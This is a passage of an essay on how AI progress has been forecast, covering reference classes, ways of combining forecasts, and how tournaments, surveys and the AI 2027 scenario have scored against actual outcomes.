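People also used "inside view" for a wide range of practices, and one well-known model of AI progress appeared on both of Kokotajlo's lists. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He worried mainly that people were trusting the other practices because of Tetlock's evidence for reference classes. He quoted an argument that forecasters must use outside-view considerations because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to look at.

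Defenders of the term replied that most of the practices on the list are forms of the same statistical reasoning. If a stranger hands out a flyer claiming that the government is hiding a cure for cancer made from entangled particles, a reader can reject the claim without knowing any physics, because nearly all such claims on flyers are false. On this view, doubting a claim because it sounds weird means using a reference class of weird claims.

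They also gave an example from AI. In the 2010s, some people argued that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI might arrive when computers match the human brain. But the roboticist Hans Moravec had already compared machines with insects in his book *Mind Children*, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that computers had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. These earlier comparisons form a small reference class that gives some reason to distrust the later one, though the evidence is weak because Bostrom may have been half joking.

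A later review of Kokotajlo's post argued that people misuse many good words, and that asking speakers what they mean is enough. Another reader kept both terms because he found it useful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms.

The replies show that the practices share a logic, but not that they are equally reliable. Flyers for miracle cures are numerous and much alike, while a surprising forecast about AI might belong with them or with surprising forecasts by well-informed people. Kokotajlo's advice is therefore sound even for people who keep the term, because someone who has to name the class and count its cases can't easily present a hunch as statistics. He suggested the word "analogy" for a small class with loose similarities.

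### Averaging, weighting and combining

A forecaster who can't choose between classes can average their predictions. For a quantity such as months of building time, the gain follows an exact rule:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the predictions

The squared error of the average prediction equals the average squared error of the individual predictions minus their spread, which is their average squared distance from their own mean. Suppose three classes predict that a school will take 18, 21 and 30 months to build, and it takes 24. Their average squared error is 27 and their spread is 26, so the average prediction of 23 months has a squared error of only 1. If the predictions had been 18, 19 and 20 months, the squared error of their average would have been 25. Averaging never has a larger squared error than picking a class at random would have on average, but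 it helps much only if the classes' errors partly cancel out. If all three classes contain only schools built before a new safety law that slows construction, their predictions will probably all be too short.

Averaging can also mislead when the classes describe different kinds of future. The midpoint between an economic doubling time of one month and one of 15 years is about seven and a half years, which neither Hanson nor Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Giving each class a probability makes more sense, because it keeps both outcomes in the forecast.

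Forecasters who weight classes or cases by similarity need evidence that the similarity matters for the outcome. Lovallo and colleagues had the revenues of many films, so they could check this, and they found that forecasts improved when similar films counted for more. Davidson could not check his ratings of the four classes this way, so they rest on his judgment. Without outcomes to test the weights against, forecasters can also adjust them until they like the answer.

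When each class comes with a model that gives probabilities, the record so far can set some of the weight. Davidson did this for his final estimate. In a simplified version, suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to two versions of his rule, one with a starting chance of 1/50 and one with 1/1000, both with *v* at 1. The chance of 64 failures in a row is (*N* − 1) ÷ (*N* + 63):

| Starting chance | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
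|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 43% | 32% | 12.4% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 68% | 1.5% |

Each model's new weight is proportional to the probability of 64 failures under that model, so the model that made the record more likely gets more weight. The combined estimate is 0.32 × 12.4 + 0.68 × 1.5, or about 5 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent under the original equal weights.

This works only if the models make different predictions about something that has already happened. Hanson's class and the general-purpose technologies are both compatible with ordinary growth until the change begins, so past growth gives little reason to favor one over the other. Combining models also can't add a possibility that all of them leave out. Davidson's framework, for example, can't represent the belief that AGI is likely to arrive between 2050 and 2070 but unlikely to arrive before or after.

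*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, though they can't solve it for an individual case. Suppose a lender uses two classes to forecast delays at 1,000 schools, and for 200 of them one class gives a 70 per cent chance of delay and the other gives 40 per cent. If 110 of those 200 schools (55 per cent) finish late, both forecasts were off by 15 points for that group, and the lender can correct them. The outcomes still don't show what the right probability was for any single school.

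AI's transformation of the economy is a single case of this kind. A forecaster can still calculate the answer under each plausible class and publish the range, as Davidson did with his 1 to 18 per cent, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice of class.

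## Which methods have predicted AI progress best?

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy may take decades to score, but forecasters have also made many smaller predictions, some of which have resolved since 2022. These covered how well AI systems would do on particular tests, how much AI companies would earn, and when an AI would solve a famous math problem. Most people underestimated progress, but some methods had much smaller errors than others.

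### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to four AI outcomes that then happened:

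| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000.

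The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. That may be why the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions.

Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a no-change forecast or a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, and the medians may have slightly beaten the no-change forecast, but they didn't beat the trend extrapolation. These comparisons pool all the subjects, so they don't show how well a trend line would have predicted the four AI outcomes.

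### Forecasts for 2025

Extrapolating trends did well in a survey run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year, and the research group Epoch AI later scored the forecasts.

| Measure | Level at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
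| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. For Cybench, Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found that some forecasters had stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in a dangerous skill.

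The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. Many people assumed revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew 4.8-fold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, though tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

These forecasters were unusual. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were used to the idea of fast progress, which probably made it easier for them to extrapolate a steep trend.

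### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares a wider range of forecasts with what happened. Several came from LEAP, a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most people lower | 94% by September 2026 |
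| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | Todd 23%, average well below that | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI can do, end of 2026 | Most people 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
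| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | Most people no | None |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had done somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters still gave it a 5 per cent chance for 2026 that summer. Eric Schmidt, the former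 head of Google, had predicted such results in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

At least one forecast about AI's business side was too high rather than too low. *How did Leopold do* grades *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The series predicted yearly revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the best figure at that time was $60 billion.

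### Splitting the difference between two trends

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. Todd often forecast something halfway between the two. Progress stayed fast, and he blamed his low forecasts mainly on that compromise.

METR measures a model's time horizon by giving it software tasks and recording how long each one takes a skilled person. A model with an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months in the most recent year or so.

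The best 80 per cent horizon at that point was about 15 minutes. The end of 2026 was 21 months away, which gives

old trend: 21 ÷ 7 = 3 doublings, or 2 hours
new trend: 21 ÷ 3.5 = 6 doublings, or 16 hours
halfway: 4.5 doublings, or 5.7 hours

Most forecasters on the panel predicted 3 hours, much closer to the old trend. AI reached 3 hours in April 2026, close to the 3.3 hours expected on the new trend, although METR had since revised its set of tasks. Todd's forecast of 6 hours was about halfway between the two trends, and in October he thought it was on track. A forecast between the trends may work in this case, but if the new trend holds, AI would end the year far above 6 hours.

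Other forecasters also expected a partial return to the old pace. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) predicted a doubling about every 170 days (5.5 months) over the next two years. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had cut their estimate from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because new models had kept to the fast trend (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

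As with rival reference classes, a forecaster who thinks the two trends are equally likely should give each a probability instead of reporting only the midpoint.

Todd's other mistake was to assume that test scores rise by a steady number of points. Early on, they tend to multiply. If a score rises from 5 to 10 per cent in six months, adding 5 points every six months gives 25 per cent after another 18 months, while doubling every six months gives 80 per cent. Growth has to slow as scores approach 100 per cent, but a forecaster who adds points will be badly wrong long before that. Todd thought his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, around the end of 2025.

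### How AI 2027 simulated the future

The best-known simulation of AI's future is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, co-wrote it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had found no good scenarios that played events all the way through.

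They wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started over. About 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people shaped the result. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, it depends on a causal claim that AI will speed up AI research. It expresses the speedup as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027. *AI 2027* warns that the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower.

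AI 2027 gave 2027 as the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but the median forecasts behind it were later. A scenario in which every step takes its most likely time will usually be too fast, just as a building schedule that leaves no room for delays usually is.

Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. He correctly predicted that AI systems would reason step by step in writing, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the US would restrict chip exports to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some misses. He expected the chip controls in 2024, but they came in 2022. AI beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy three years earlier than he expected, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive.

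### How closely events have followed the scenario

*AI 2027* includes many numbers so that readers can check the story. The method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with it, and stretch or shrink the rest of the timeline to match. If the scenario puts an event 12 months ahead and it takes 16, events are moving at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace.

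In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace at about 65 per cent.

- **Coding tests:** The scenario had SWE-bench Verified at 85 per cent by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5 per cent.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's yearly rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
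- **Time horizons:** Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace of a typical run of their model, but only 66 per cent of the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

The result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the result is averaged by category instead. By August 2026 more data were available, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated 70 to 90 per cent.

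These grades are self-assessments. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged progress to be about a month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. A reader pointed out that the scenario was then less than six months old, so a month's delay meant progress was perhaps 20 to 25 per cent slower than the scenario.

If progress continues at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, the events it sets in January 2027 would happen between March and October 2027. That assumes a constant pace, which is doubtful because the later chapters depend on a different process from the earlier ones. The story's record so far is mostly a test of its straight-line extrapolations.

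### Criticisms of the model behind the scenario

*AI 2027* supported its dates with a separate mathematical model, which drew the most detailed criticism. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal, examined how the model predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply.

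The authors gave about 40 per cent weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.65. Added up without end, the series comes to

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. One reader tested this by running the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The original model allowed no uncertainty in the 10 per cent figure, and titotal found little justification for it.

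When run backwards, the model implied that AI research was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the authors estimated that AI tools had made it only 3 to 30 per cent faster. The authors also fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen.

The most general objection was that 11 data points can't determine the shape of a curve. titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted the same data, and they gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from within a year to about ten years away, with one curve never reaching that level.

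The AI Futures Project admitted several errors in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Fixing the bug behind the backwards run moved the median date by nine months. With Lifland's settings, all the corrections moved the median date from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 per cent.

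They still defended a curve that speeds up. By METR's definition, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually reach infinity if such an AI is possible. They also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes few new skills, unlike going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. These arguments support an eventual speed-up, but they don't show that one had begun in 2025 or how strong it would be.

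The *AI 2027* team also replied that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but the model adds little independent support for 2027. In a comment on *AI 2027*, they wrote that they had formed their views and mostly finished the story before METR published its time horizons. A model built afterwards with so many adjustable settings could fit almost any date.

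### The November 2026 update

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues also used a simpler forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected the gain to double every five months and guessed that AI could replace a company's programmers once it made them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Reaching that takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The three researchers' full forecasts had medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland's range was the widest, with a 10 per cent chance that AI would reach this point only after 2070.

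METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance.

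In the update, all of the forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when they used only the runs that matched METR's estimate.

This forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. A co-author of the scenario had already conceded, in a comment on an article on the blog Second Thoughts, that any estimate of AI's effect on research speed is an educated guess because nobody can observe the effect directly. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values much closer to the model's prediction. Still, the update shows that the people who simulated AI's future in the most detail, and expected the fastest progress, may also have underestimated how soon AI would speed up its own development.

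### Which methods did better on what

Extending the recent trend has the best record on AI's abilities. It would have predicted METR's time horizons for April 2026 closely, and people who used trends did well on most of the AI Digest questions. But forecasters who assumed revenue would keep tripling were far too low, and those who expected SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly towards 90 per cent were too high. Forecasters also have to choose how far back the recent trend goes, and in early 2025 they could have defended the seven-month doubling time as the better-supported trend.

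Forecasts that assumed a return to the older, slower trend did badly, judging by Todd's explanation of his own errors and the panel's low forecasts for time horizons and test scores.

The record of base rates is less clear. Superforecasters, who tend to use them, were furthest off on the tournament's AI questions. But the tournament's results don't show how people arrived at their probabilities. Nobody seems to have taken a simple frequency, such as how often past systems reached a given score within three years, and scored it as a forecast on the same questions.

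Forecasts of little change in GDP and employment have held up so far. US output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with growth at the low end of its recent range. Almost everyone made these forecasts, including Todd, who expected fast progress in AI's abilities, so their success doesn't help much in telling good methods from bad ones.

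An earlier tournament on Metaculus showed a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI research, analyzed the results and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

### Why did so many forecasters expect too little?

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to didn't think there was anything to explain. A good method can still miss several times in a row, especially if the period was unusual. In Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, there is an example of how this can happen. If a pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting each year, people who say 0 will usually have a better record than people who say 2. Over 50 years with exactly one pandemic, the Brier scores are

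always 2 per cent: (49 × 0.02² + 0.98²) ÷ 50 = 0.0196
always 0 per cent: 1 ÷ 50 = 0.0200

Until a pandemic happens, forecasters who give it a 0% chance score better than those who give it a small chance, and even afterward the difference in scores is tiny. Similarly, a few years of fast AI progress aren't enough to show that it was unreasonable to allow for a slowdown. But forecasters underestimated AI's abilities in the Metaculus tournament, in the 2022 tournament, and in 2025 and 2026, so the error wasn't limited to one year.

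Those misses are related, though, because the same advances raise scores on many tests at once. Someone who underestimated the general pace of progress would miss all four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, so the misses may amount to little more than one mistake. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), and the experts' about 1 in 500.

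Unfamiliarity with AI seems to explain part of the gap. Experts gave the tournament's AI outcomes two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, and the AI Digest survey attracted people who followed the field closely. But the 1,000 researchers who expected a Millennium-level problem to be solved around 2054 also knew AI well. Sempere suggests that skilled forecasters may have learned habits from short-term questions that don't suit longer ones, such as expecting things to change slowly. Forecasts also depend on who takes part. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, was more willing to expect large changes from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

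Base rates may also fail when the process that produced them changes. A retrospective by Alexander, which a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, discusses Ajeya Cotra's detailed model of when AI would transform the world. The model closely predicted company spending and the price of computing. But Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of AlexNet-level image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy gains. She assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, while the true figure for leading AI systems was about 200 per cent. Over five years, these rates compound to 3.7-fold and 243-fold improvements.

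Cotra's error came partly from her choice of reference class. She used an old, well-studied task that was a poor match for new systems, and better-matched tasks would have given a faster rate. Similarly, the seven-month doubling time was a sound average for 2019 to 2025, but that period included years before companies began training models to work as agents.

This makes a change of trend the most likely main cause, and the link between questions made its effect look worse. This doesn't mean forecasters should always expect acceleration. METR warned in 2025 that the faster pace might come from a one-off gain that would run out. The faster pace had not ended by April 2026, but nobody could have known that from the data a year earlier.

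### Forecasters who still expect a slower course

Many forecasters now expect faster AI progress than they used to. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reported in spring that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Other forecasters still expect the largest changes to take much longer.

FutureSearch (2025) helped write the forecast behind *AI 2027* but expected a superhuman coder to take about three times as long as the other authors did. Six months after the scenario came out, it still argued for the longer estimate, citing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who gave "Actually making it work" as the short answer to what was holding back coding agents.

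Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for longer timelines, though he doesn't expect slow progress on tests. He thinks test scores are less informative about when AI will be able to do whole jobs. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

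Good short-term forecasts don't show who is right about the long term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.
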